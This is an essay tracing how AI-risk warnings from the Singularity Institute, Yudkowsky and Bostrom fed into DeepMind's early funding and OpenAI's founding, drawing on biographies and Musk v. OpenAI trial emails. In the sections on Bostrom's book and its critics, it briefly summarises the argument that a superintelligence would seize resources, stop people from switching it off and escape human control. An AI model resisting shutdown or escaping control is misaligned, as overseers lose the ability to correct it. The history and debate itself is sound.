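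Legg had certainly been following the Institute, however. In a 2009 blog post on how to fund safe AGI, he wrote that "from the outside" the Institute seemed to think building AGI was so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project, working towards a design it could prove correct, had any hope of being safe. Legg thought that relying on one project would almost certainly fail. He proposed an organisation that would act like a venture capital firm, backing several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background until one team got close to AGI, and then concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

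This post is better evidence of the Institute's influence than the talk is. Kurzweil's forecasts explain why Legg expected AGI but not why he worried about it, and he told Patel that he had been worried since well before DeepMind. It is reasonable to infer that the Institute shaped his views on safety, partly by giving him a plan to disagree with. If so, Legg already intended to build AGI when he encountered the Institute's warnings, and he concluded that he should build it differently.

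### What Hassabis wanted before he met Legg

Hassabis met Legg in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Everyone who has written about Hassabis at length says he had by then been planning a career in AI for more than a decade. The biographer Sebastian Mallaby interviewed him many times for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind. Mallaby said in an interview (Ferriss 2026, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*) that Hassabis had been determined to build powerful AI since he was about 17. Hassabis told him that the decisive influence was *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and formal systems. He concluded from it that computers would one day be able to do whatever a human brain can.

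That account comes from Hassabis, and founders like to present their lives as a single mission, but other people remember something similar. Charles Matthews ran the Go tournament that Hassabis entered as a Cambridge student. He told Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation for the magazine *1843*, that Hassabis at 20 already thought certain things had to be in place before he could go into AI at the level he wanted. In 1997 Hassabis told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player. Hassabis ran a computer games company from 1998 to 2005, which Matthews believes he founded simply to learn how to manage people. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience to find out how the brain handles memory and concepts.

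A review of Mallaby's book on the blog Millicosm dates Hassabis's ambition to build AGI later, to near the end of his doctorate. The two versions may differ only in how specific his plan had become. It is well documented that Hassabis already meant to work on AI when he met Legg, but the claim that he had meant to build AGI since he was 17 depends mainly on his own memory. The Institute has no part in either version. Mallaby writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd", in a passage quoted in a LessWrong review of the book.

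According to the same passage, Hassabis did share one of that crowd's assumptions, that AI was most likely to be safe if a single project stayed well ahead of everyone else. He imagined elite scientists working on it together in a secluded research centre. This resembles the Institute's belief that a careful group should be the first to build advanced AI. But Mallaby compares the idea to the secret wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb and to *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel in which a gifted boy saves humanity from aliens. Hassabis read the novel when he was around 30 and gave it to his wife so that she would understand him better.

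A lecture that Legg himself gave in 2009 may have finally prompted the founding of DeepMind. Mallaby told Ferriss that the company came about because of this lecture, and a video of it is still online. Legg said that algorithms were improving, data was accumulating and computers were getting faster, so superintelligence would arrive in about 2030. Then he said, with an excited smile, that it might be impossible to control. When somebody in the audience pointed out that he had offered no remedy, Legg repeated the question and giggled. Mallaby thought the laughter was a natural response to something too absurd to take in.

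Legg's lecture was mostly hype, but it included a warning. Any link between the Institute and Hassabis's decision runs through Legg, and depends on the warning having mattered more to Hassabis than the forecast, which Legg had based on Kurzweil's argument about computers and data. Nobody has shown that the warning mattered more.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

The Institute's part in finding the money is much clearer. In August 2010 Hassabis gave a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco called "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI". DeepMind still lists it on *Demis Hassabis*, a page accompanying an episode of the company's podcast. Hassabis argued that earlier researchers had tried either to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's wiring, and that it would be better to imitate the brain's general methods of processing information. The name DeepMind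 appeared on his first slide, and Hodson says this was the first public reference to the company.

According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and the lecture was an excuse to speak briefly with Thiel, who funded the conference. Hassabis refused to be interviewed for the article, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous, so this is one reporter's reconstruction. But Hassabis has said publicly that he planned his approach. He knew that Thiel loved chess, and Business Insider quotes him as saying that he, a former child champion, thought chess would be his "unique hook in". Thiel agreed to meet him, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman the next day.

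The most contested step is how Hassabis first came to talk to Thiel. Mallaby's book, as summarised in Millicosm's review, says that Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him there to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel. Hodson's account of the meeting does not mention Yudkowsky. The accounts are compatible, because Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have used chess to get a proper meeting. The introduction is well reported, though not in any record from the time, so Rob Bensinger goes too far if he means that this part is a myth.

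Hassabis could probably have reached Thiel without Yudkowsky's introduction. He had already picked out Thiel, got himself onto the programme of the Summit, which Thiel paid for, and prepared something to talk about. The Summit would have been much harder to replace, because it brought a London neuroscientist with no product into the same room as one of the few rich investors who took AGI seriously. So the Institute probably helped DeepMind more by running the Summit and putting Hassabis on the stage than Yudkowsky did by introducing him. Legg's connections may also have helped with the invitation, but that is a guess.

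Hassabis said in 2017 that Thiel decided to invest during their first meeting. According to Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), the investment followed some weeks later. Both accounts can be right, since Thiel could have decided at the meeting and completed the deal weeks later. DeepMind was officially founded on 15 November 2010, about three months after the Summit.

### Why Founders Fund invested, and how much

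Thiel invested through his venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Hodson reports that DeepMind raised £2 million, £1.4 million of it from Thiel. Business Insider puts Thiel's share at about $2.25 million, citing reporting by Cade Metz and colleagues in the *New York Times*. The two figures match at roughly the exchange rate of the time, $1.60 to the pound. Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund paid $2 million for half the company, at a valuation of $4 million. That valuation looks too low if Hodson's total is also right, because the other investors' £600,000 would then have bought about another fifth and left the founders with less than a third. Mallaby's half may be the share that all the first-round investors bought together.

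Mallaby gives most of the credit for the deal to Luke Nosek, another partner in the firm. Nosek had worked with Thiel at PayPal and had pushed Founders Fund to put more and more money into SpaceX. In 2010 he was looking for the next Elon Musk, and he was immediately taken with Hassabis. Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and he and the other partners disliked the idea of a company in London. Nosek promised to fly over for the board meetings. Thiel also let partners back a company without the others' agreement, because he thought that voting would produce a portfolio of safe startups that nobody objected to. A firm that decided by vote might well have turned DeepMind down.

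Thiel's own motives are less clear. He told Mallaby that founders with a mission tend to have one company inside them, and that for Hassabis it was building AGI. Hassabis would have been happy to do the work at a university. At the Institute's 2009 Summit, Thiel had said that his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He had been on the Institute's board of advisers for three years by then. This is good evidence for Scott Alexander's view that investors would hear about the power of AI and discount the danger. But it doesn't show that the Institute had made Thiel believe in AGI, and no account of Nosek's enthusiasm mentions the Institute.

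As the later rounds got bigger, other partners at Founders Fund asked whether DeepMind would have a product. Hassabis thought this showed that they did not understand AGI, which he expected to transform every product or make it obsolete. Nosek assured him that the firm would lead the third round, but at the last minute it decided only to contribute. According to the LessWrong review, by late 2012 Thiel considered DeepMind too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was spending about half his time raising money in California, which he hated. In January 2014 he sold the company to Google for around $600 million. Hodson puts the return for Thiel and the other early investors at 5,000 per cent.

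### Who else might have paid

Most investors in 2010 would have turned down an AGI company. Mallaby describes the period as a deep "AI winter", when the field had lost money and interest, and points out that AI could not yet recognise a photograph of a cat. Legg remembers AGI as a fringe term. Before the Summit, Hassabis's best prospect was David Gammon, a financier whom Mallaby calls eccentric. Gammon spoke of "a deeply religious aspect to AGI" and thought of it as finding God's algorithm. So Hassabis had at least one possible backer outside the Institute's circle, although he had not secured him.

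Other names came later, and accounts of DeepMind's beginnings often mix up the rounds:

| Investor | Part in DeepMind | Connection to the Institute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund (Thiel and Nosek) | Main investor in the first round; contributed to the third without leading it | Thiel advised the Institute and funded its Summit | Several independent accounts |
| David Gammon | Open to investing before the Summit | None reported | Mallaby's interview with him |
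| Jaan Tallinn's fund | Second and third rounds only, about 1 per cent | Tallinn was a donor | Tallinn's own statement |
| Horizons Ventures, the firm of the Hong Kong investor Li Ka-shing | Early backer, round not stated | None reported | Neuron Makers, an online history with no named author |
| Elon Musk | Small stake before the sale to Google | None reported at that date | Reviews of Mallaby's book |

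Tallinn took no part in DeepMind's first funding round. The most common mistake is to name him alongside Thiel as one of the two men who funded the company at the start, and Tallinn corrected a post that said this, calling the sentence "moderately misleading". His investment fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Tallinn helped to pay for the Institute's fundraiser at the end of 2010, so counting him as a first-round investor with Thiel makes DeepMind look like a project of the Institute's donors. Thiel is the only Institute donor known to have been in the first round, and his firm invested largely because of a partner with no reported connection to the Institute.

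Belonging to the Institute's circle was also not enough to bring in money for AGI. Goertzel, once the Institute's director of research, had been trying to build AGI for longer than Hassabis. Yet he explained in a blog post that his company could fund only a small amount of work on OpenCog, the project the Institute had helped to start, by attaching it to paid application projects. Hassabis got money for AGI after a single visit. The comparison is rough, because the two men had very different technical ideas and Hassabis was by all accounts an exceptional salesman.

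The chance of finding another backer also improved quickly. In 2012 a program called AlexNet, from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, beat its rivals at recognising images, and large technology companies began competing for AI researchers. Thiel's money was therefore hardest to replace in the first two years, when DeepMind hired its early staff. Hassabis was determined and would probably have kept looking if Thiel had declined, but no one can know whether Gammon or anyone else would have invested enough for him to hire the same team.

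### What Thiel said later

Thiel came to dislike what the Institute had turned into, but for a different reason from the one its critics give. The blog post *Peter Thiel's second thoughts about funding Eliezer Yudkowsky and friends* (2023) partly transcribes a talk in which he discussed it at the Oxford Union, a student debating society. Thiel recalled that in about 2003 people still told a utopian story about AI, even if they had misgivings about biotechnology or nuclear power. He remembered the Singularity Institute as "accelerationist", meaning it wanted faster technological progress, with the proviso that "we need of course to be a little bit careful".

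By 2015, when he got back in touch with people from that time, they no longer seemed to be pushing AI as hard. He thought the Institute had declined into an "escapist Burning Man camp" and had gone from transhumanism to a "Luddite" wish to slow AI down. He felt that Yudkowsky confirmed this in an April 2022 post announcing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem and should aim to die with dignity.

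In the transcribed passage, Thiel objects to the Institute's caution but does not mention DeepMind or express any regret about funding it. He dates that caution surprisingly late, given that the Institute was already warning of catastrophe throughout the years when he advised it. He was recalling events from up to twenty years earlier, in a talk about technological stagnation, so he may have exaggerated the change. But his account matches what he said at the Summit in 2009, so one of the Institute's most important early supporters seems to have believed for years that it existed to speed up AI.

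## How fear of superintelligence led to OpenAI

OpenAI began five years after DeepMind, and its founders said they wanted to prevent Google, DeepMind's owner, from controlling AGI alone. We know much more about their reasons than about those of DeepMind's founders, because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and the case made many private emails public. Musk, Altman and several colleagues also testified at the trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

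### Musk, Hassabis and Larry Page

The earliest warning Musk describes in his lawsuit came from Demis Hassabis. According to Musk's *Complaint* (2024), the two men met in 2012 at the SpaceX factory and discussed the greatest threats to society. Musk wanted to settle Mars partly so that humanity would survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis pointed out that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow people to Mars and destroy the colony. According to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026), Musk said nothing for a full minute, and he later invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the technology.

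So a warning about AI brought money to an AGI laboratory. Scott Alexander accuses MIRI of having this effect, but in this case the laboratory's own chief executive gave the warning. Musk also repeats a report that another DeepMind investor left a meeting with Hassabis saying, presumably as a joke, that the best thing he could have done for the human race was to shoot Hassabis on the spot. Both men were investors in DeepMind despite their fear.

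Musk alleges that in 2013 he told his friend Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran the company, that AI systems might replace humans or drive them to extinction. Page answered that this would just be the next stage of evolution, and called Musk a "specist" for favouring his own species. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, quotes Musk as telling the jury: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist.'"

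In that testimony, however, Musk dated the conversation to 2015. The earlier date would mean that he was already alarmed before Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. It also fits better with how he reacted when he learned, at the end of 2013, that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, the investor who had championed DeepMind at Founders Fund, tried to raise the money for a rival bid. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour on Skype in an upstairs closet, trying to talk Hassabis out of the sale. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. Musk and Page may have had the same argument more than once, since Musk says he often raised the subject with Page.

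The bid failed, and the sale to Google went through in January 2014. Page agreed to set up a safety council with Musk as a member. According to R&D World, it met once, at SpaceX. Musk says he decided after that meeting that the council was a façade meant to slow down any regulation of AI.

By this time Musk feared that a superintelligence might destroy humanity whoever built it, which was Hassabis's point about Mars. Separately, he feared that Page would control it, and this was the fear he raised in his plea to Hassabis.

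### Bostrom's book and the Puerto Rico conference

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would pursue its goal very effectively, whatever the goal was. Almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. Nobody knew how to give such a machine a goal compatible with human survival, or how to restrain a machine that lacked one. Bostrom called this the control problem.

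Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk once said 'with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Pastis, 2023) quotes what he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that October. He was comparing AI developers to the man in horror stories who has a pentagram and holy water and feels sure he can control the demon. The comparison was a fair summary of Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous to anyone who built it.

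If Musk was already arguing with Page about extinction in 2013, the book cannot have started his fear, though it may have given him a clearer argument and an Oxford philosopher to cite. Its influence on Altman is easier to see. In early 2014, before the book came out, he wrote on his blog that AGI would "be the biggest development in technology ever" and that the companies doing well at it were very secretive. A year later, on 25 February 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic and repeated its main point, that a machine could wipe people out without being evil, simply because they were in the way of some other goal.

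Between those two posts, in January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where university researchers and people from AI companies, including DeepMind, met Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who had been giving the warnings. Musk also attended. Many leading AI researchers signed the organisers' open letter calling for research on how to make AI reliable and beneficial. Later that month Musk gave FLI $10 million, which it distributed as grants for this kind of research. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction to the subject for general readers, cites the gift as evidence that serious people were worried.

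Yudkowsky has since said of a conference on what to do about the risk of an AI disaster that "what came out of that conference was OpenAI" (quoted on Quotewise). He was presumably talking about the Puerto Rico conference, but its link to OpenAI is looser than he suggests. Its direct results were the letter and the grants, and none of the released emails in which Altman and Musk planned OpenAI mentions it. In court, Musk talked about private dinners instead. He said that in 2015 he "had many dinners with many people talking about AI safety", including Altman, according to techyes' live coverage of the trial, *Here we are in 2026 and AI is scary smart* (2026). His complaint quotes a report that he held these dinners to discuss ways to "counter Google and promote AI safety", so he was already treating the two aims as one.

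### From a letter on regulation to a laboratory

Altman first responded to the danger by asking for regulation. In a second blog post, in March 2015, he proposed that governments watch any group getting close to superhuman AI and impose safeguards on it. For example, developers past a certain point might have to work on computers with no network connection. He also wanted governments to fund groups that followed the rules, especially for safety research.

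At the end of the post, Altman thanked the people who had read drafts, including Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy and especially Dario Amodei. MIRI was therefore in direct contact with Altman a few months before he proposed OpenAI, and the post he published after hearing its director's comments called for regulation. But Altman also wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", whereas the danger Bostrom had warned of did not depend on anybody being bad.

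Later that month Altman asked Musk to help him draft an open letter to the US government. Hassabis heard about the letter in April and wrote to Musk, who replied that good regulation "may very well accelerate AI in the long term". He reasoned that without regulation an AI might cause great harm, and governments would then ban the research. So neither Altman nor Musk was asking for AI development to stop. Musk also says that he met President Obama in 2015 and argued for regulation, which never came. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked whether anyone but Musk had ever claimed that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026).

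Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk in an email on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". Since somebody was going to build it, he preferred "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought it could hire many of the top fifty or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the staff would earn what they might at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

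A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to build the first general AI and use it to give individuals more power, and safety would be "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Open Philanthropy's main funder. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

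In the same email, Altman now thought they should release the letter to the government only once the laboratory was under way, with a message about what constraints the world needed. According to Musk's complaint, the letter came out that October with more than eleven thousand signatures, including Stephen Hawking's, but this seems to confuse it with one of FLI's open letters.

### How the warning changed its meaning

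MIRI and Bostrom warned that nobody knew how to build a superintelligence safely, while Altman warned in his email of May 2015 that the wrong people might build one first. Someone who accepted the first warning would arrive at the second only if they also believed that nobody can stop AI and that the right people could make it safe. Altman gave some thought to whether AI could be stopped. He seems to have taken for granted that the right people could make it safe, since he listed safety as a requirement for the project, as if a good enough team could meet it.

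Yudkowsky objected to this in his remarks about the conference. He said the problem with AI was that "nobody knows how to build the thing", and never that "secret elites" might get it. If he is right, it makes little difference whether Google or a charity switches on the AI.

Even on Yudkowsky's view, though, it matters somewhat who builds AI. A careful builder would take longer, because it would test its designs and perhaps refuse to switch them on. The Singularity Institute had justified its plan to build Friendly AI in this way, and Altman's reasoning in his email has the same structure. The similarity gives some support to the idea that the Institute's plan served as an example, although nothing in the emails shows that Altman got his reasoning from the Institute. He could have reached the same conclusion independently once he had decided that AI was unstoppable.

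The argument for a careful builder also has a weakness when somebody else is already in the lead. The leader can be careful only while it has time to spare, and a new competitor reduces that time. Starting a second laboratory to make AI safer therefore makes sense only if the new laboratory will be more careful than the first by enough to offset the hurry it causes. In the released emails from 2015, neither Altman nor Musk asks how Google would react.

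Musk had made the same change earlier, during his quarrel with Page. Page's reported indifference to human extinction made it natural to see him as the danger, whatever the machine might do by itself. Musk testified that he then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quotes his answer as "An open-source nonprofit". Anyone may read and reuse an open-source program, so this would prevent Google from having a monopoly, but it would not help the makers of an AI to control it.

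### A launch written for recruits

Altman brought in Greg Brockman, the former chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. They both wanted Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher who had helped create AlexNet, to lead the science. In November 2015 Brockman sent Musk a draft of the public announcement. Brockman hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and make people talk about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

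Musk thought that the proposed $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Brockman to announce a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. He gave about $38 million, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026), or more than $44 million, according to his own complaint.

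Three days before the announcement came out, Musk wrote to Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". They then exchanged drafts of the opening paragraphs. Both drafts warned against a concentration of power without mentioning that AI might escape human control. Altman wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". An AI like that does what its user wants, so the drafts assumed that the problem Bostrom's book was about had already been solved.

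OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. The journalist Steven Levy asked them whether their work might produce something that surpassed human intelligence. Altman said he expected it would, but that everyone could use it, not "just Google". Levy asked what would happen if a villain used it. Altman replied that most people were good, and that many AIs together could stop the occasional bad actor.

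OpenAI could not match its rivals' pay, but its mission helped it hire. It first offered its founding staff $175,000 a year. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, and Brockman was trying to recruit another researcher who earned $800,000 at Facebook. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer. He told Musk that the staff were in good spirits and saying that DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. The next day OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000, but its pay was still well below Facebook's.

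So a moral purpose persuaded some sought-after researchers to accept less money. The emails refer only to "the mission", so it is unclear whether the recruits cared about safety, open research or keeping AI out of one company's hands. Sutskever valued openness partly because it helped with hiring. He wrote in January 2016 that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AGI.

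Sutskever hesitated between Google and OpenAI until the day of the launch. Musk says that his phone call to Sutskever settled the matter, and that Page never spoke to Musk again. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, an article on the trial documents, quotes Musk's sworn statement that Page, Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin "did everything they could to keep Ilya".

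### How much of it was fear?

At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers presented Musk as a competitor with a grudge. Savitt did not dispute that AGI was dangerous. He suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, and that Musk was at least as interested in profiting from AGI as anyone at OpenAI.

Some of the evidence supports him. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and began discussing a profit-making company. OpenAI (2024) published messages from those talks and says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Sutskever objected in an email in September 2017. He reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and that Musk feared Hassabis would create one, so he wrote that it was a bad idea to choose a structure in which Musk could become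 a dictator himself. Musk gave up his position as co-chair in February 2018. *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT* (Berger, 2023) covers a 2023 interview in which he called himself a "huge idiot" for letting go of OpenAI. He started a rival company, xAI, the same year.

Musk's earlier behaviour is harder to explain by ambition alone. Before he agreed to fund a laboratory, he had talked to Page, tried to stop Google from buying DeepMind, joined Google's safety council, paid for safety research and helped to draft a letter on regulation. If he had only wanted an AI business, he could have started one in 2013. His private messages are consistent with this. In February 2016, long before he had a lawsuit to prepare for, he told Brockman and Altman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

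That email also shows that by then Musk was afraid of DeepMind winning. Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher there who had reported to Hassabis, called most of what the emails said about the company "absolute rubbish". The Decoder (2024) quotes him as saying that he and his colleagues "were simply scientists, figuring out intelligence", and that Musk had abused their openness. But the worry about Google's dominance had some basis. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, agreed under questioning that Google had been by far the leading company in machine learning around 2015.

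Altman's motives are less clear. He set out the danger plainly in blog posts in early 2015, when he had no AI laboratory to promote. According to Fortune (2026), he testified that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", and that this was part of the reason for starting OpenAI. But he was also asking for help from a rich man who he knew was frightened of Google, and he planned from the beginning to build the first AGI. An undated note among the trial documents includes the line "Being the Kings of AI is not so bad". PC Gamer attributes it to Altman, but the attribution is uncertain, and the note seems to have been written some time after the founding.

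The court did not settle any of this. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had filed his claims too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer announced an appeal. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

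The documents support the view that fear of superintelligence was one of Musk's real reasons for funding OpenAI, and probably one of Altman's for proposing it. But fear alone does not explain why they started a laboratory instead of continuing with the letter or research grants; they must also have wanted to beat Google.

### The first critics

Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, six days after OpenAI's launch. He imagined people in 1920 who fear that one country will get the atomic bomb first. They invent a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but it destroys half the world if the builder makes a mistake. Then they mail the instructions to every household so that no country can have a monopoly.

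Alexander thought that Musk and Altman should worry about Dr Amoral, who doesn't care about safety and wants to finish first. They had instead discussed what would happen if a Dr Evil used a superintelligence, but Alexander would have been delighted to hear that anyone could control one. Dr Amoral is always faster than Dr Good, who stops to test things. The hope had been that the best researchers would all join Dr Good, but if Dr Good publishes his discoveries as he goes along, Dr Amoral can download them, skip the testing and switch the machine on.

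His argument relied on two assumptions he took from Bostrom. The first was that AI might go from far below human ability to far above it very quickly (a "hard takeoff"), and the second was that such an AI would be difficult to control. He accepted that OpenAI's approach made sense if AI improved slowly and did what people told it to, because many AIs of similar strength could then keep one another in check. He thought the founders had given up protection against human extinction to guard against monopoly, without making a good case for doing so.

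The essay soon reached the founders. On 2 January 2016 Hassabis emailed Musk a link to it, warning that open-sourcing AI was no "panacea" and might increase the risk to the world. His name was blacked out when the email first became public, but it appears in a trial exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026). Hassabis had an obvious interest in discouraging a competitor, but he was also using the safety argument correctly. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Sutskever agreed that if there was a hard takeoff, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should share less science later on, and Musk replied only "Yup". Sutskever did not suggest that OpenAI should reconsider trying to build AGI.

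The Future of Life Institute, which had brought Musk and the AI researchers together, republished Alexander's early attack on OpenAI on its own website. Alexander was unsure he was right. He noted that Musk, Altman and Peter Thiel, another backer, were deeply concerned about AI risk, and he hoped they knew something he didn't. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying faster than anyone had expected, and he wondered whether OpenAI was an "act of desperation".

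Yudkowsky judged OpenAI's launch more harshly, writing in 2021 that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and that nothing else its founders did in their lives could matter by comparison. He thought a "nascent spirit of cooperation" had been growing among the people who worked on AI, and that Musk destroyed it by shifting the question to who should own the technology.

Others doubted that there was much cooperation to destroy. When Alexander wrote in 2023 that everyone in the early 2010s had been trying to avoid an AI race, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked who "everyone" was, since it certainly did not include Nvidia, the big technology companies or the universities. The record up to 2015 partly supports the commenter. It consists mainly of an open letter, a round of grants and a safety council that met once, while companies were already paying very high salaries to hire researchers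 away from one another. But OpenAI did make relations worse straight away. Altman told Musk that, by the day of the launch, DeepMind's managers were cornering OpenAI's recruits at the field's main conference.

### Money from Open Philanthropy

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, hoping to influence how the laboratory handled safety, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, gave nearly $20 million that year, about twice the grant's annual average.

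Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI is the kind of help that Rob Bensinger complained about. It differs from publicity because Open Philanthropy chose the recipient and knew that it was trying to build AGI, whereas people who warn the public cannot choose who hears them or what those listeners do. Open Philanthropy's responsibility for the effects of the grant is therefore more direct than any responsibility Bostrom has for what his readers did. But the grant came more than a year after OpenAI's launch, so it cannot have helped to create the organisation.

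### What Musk said in 2026

By July 2017 OpenAI's leaders were saying that safety depended on OpenAI leading the field. Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He wanted to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible, and to increase the staff from 55 to 200 by the start of 2020. Musk thought even this was too slow. In December 2018 he told Altman and Brockman that without a dramatic change, OpenAI had no chance of mattering compared with DeepMind.

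Musk was badly wrong about that, and he has since said that the project worked against his original purpose. In July 2026 he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which then more or less had a monopoly on AI. Former OpenAI staff later founded Anthropic, which he called the current leader. He said these events had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention" (transcript in *Elon Musk on AI*, 2026).

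This admission is notable because it comes from OpenAI's largest early donor, but it also serves his interests. He now runs a competing AI company, and he added that all roads seem to lead to faster AI, so one can either be sad about it or "join the club". If so, founding OpenAI may have changed the timing very little, and he has less to regret than his first statement implies.

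## How much difference the warnings made

### What Altman said

People who blame Yudkowsky for the AI race usually quote Sam Altman. On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman posted that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind raise money when AGI was "extremely outside the overton window" (the range of ideas respectable people will discuss), and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the post, presented it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed Altman and his fellow developers for the coming end of the human race.

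Altman knows first-hand what got him interested in AGI and why he proposed OpenAI, but he had no known part in DeepMind's funding in 2010 and may have heard about it from Peter Thiel. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Thiel and Altman used to discuss DeepMind's progress. Hagey also reports that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation pushed Altman towards "hard tech", including AI, when he ran Y Combinator. So Altman's interest had at least one other source.

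The post also served Altman's interests by making one of his fiercest critics look like a founder of the industry and by implying that warning about AI is much the same as building it. That is a good reason to ignore the superlative, which nobody could check anyway, but the three specific claims need to be checked one by one.

The claim about DeepMind has gained support since Altman made it. Ngo's retrospective, *What just happened?*, quotes Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Thiel, as writing that "Eliezer Yudkowsky’s endorsement meant a lot". Thiel had known Yudkowsky for about six years, and DeepMind was the first company Yudkowsky had recommended. Shane Legg remembers Yudkowsky describing the founders as some of the smartest people in AI, though Ngo suspects this is a loose paraphrase. Demis Hassabis could probably have reached Thiel anyway, but he could not have provided such an endorsement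 himself. Still, Luke Nosek did more than Thiel to push the investment through.

There is less evidence for the claim about OpenAI. The released emails from 2015 don't show Yudkowsky influencing the decision to start OpenAI, and the influences on record are Bostrom's book and Musk's quarrel with Larry Page. Altman may have meant that Yudkowsky's ideas influenced him, even if he got them from someone else, but only he can confirm that.

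### What MIRI's defenders say

In April 2026, Bensinger called Scott Alexander's accusation a myth, citing a thread Yudkowsky had just posted on X. Bensinger thought the story had spread partly because Altman is good at promoting narratives that help him. "I don't think MIRI accelerated timelines on net," he wrote, and he doubted that any acceleration was large.

Bensinger denied a bigger claim than Alexander had made. He summarised the charge as being that a more strategic MIRI might not have "started the deep learning revolution". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, came out of universities, and nobody seriously thinks MIRI started it. One can reject that claim and still accept what Alexander said about Silicon Valley, DeepMind's funders, and Altman and Musk. The words "on net" also leave room for MIRI to have sped AI up in some ways and slowed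 it down in others, presumably by persuading some talented people not to build it.

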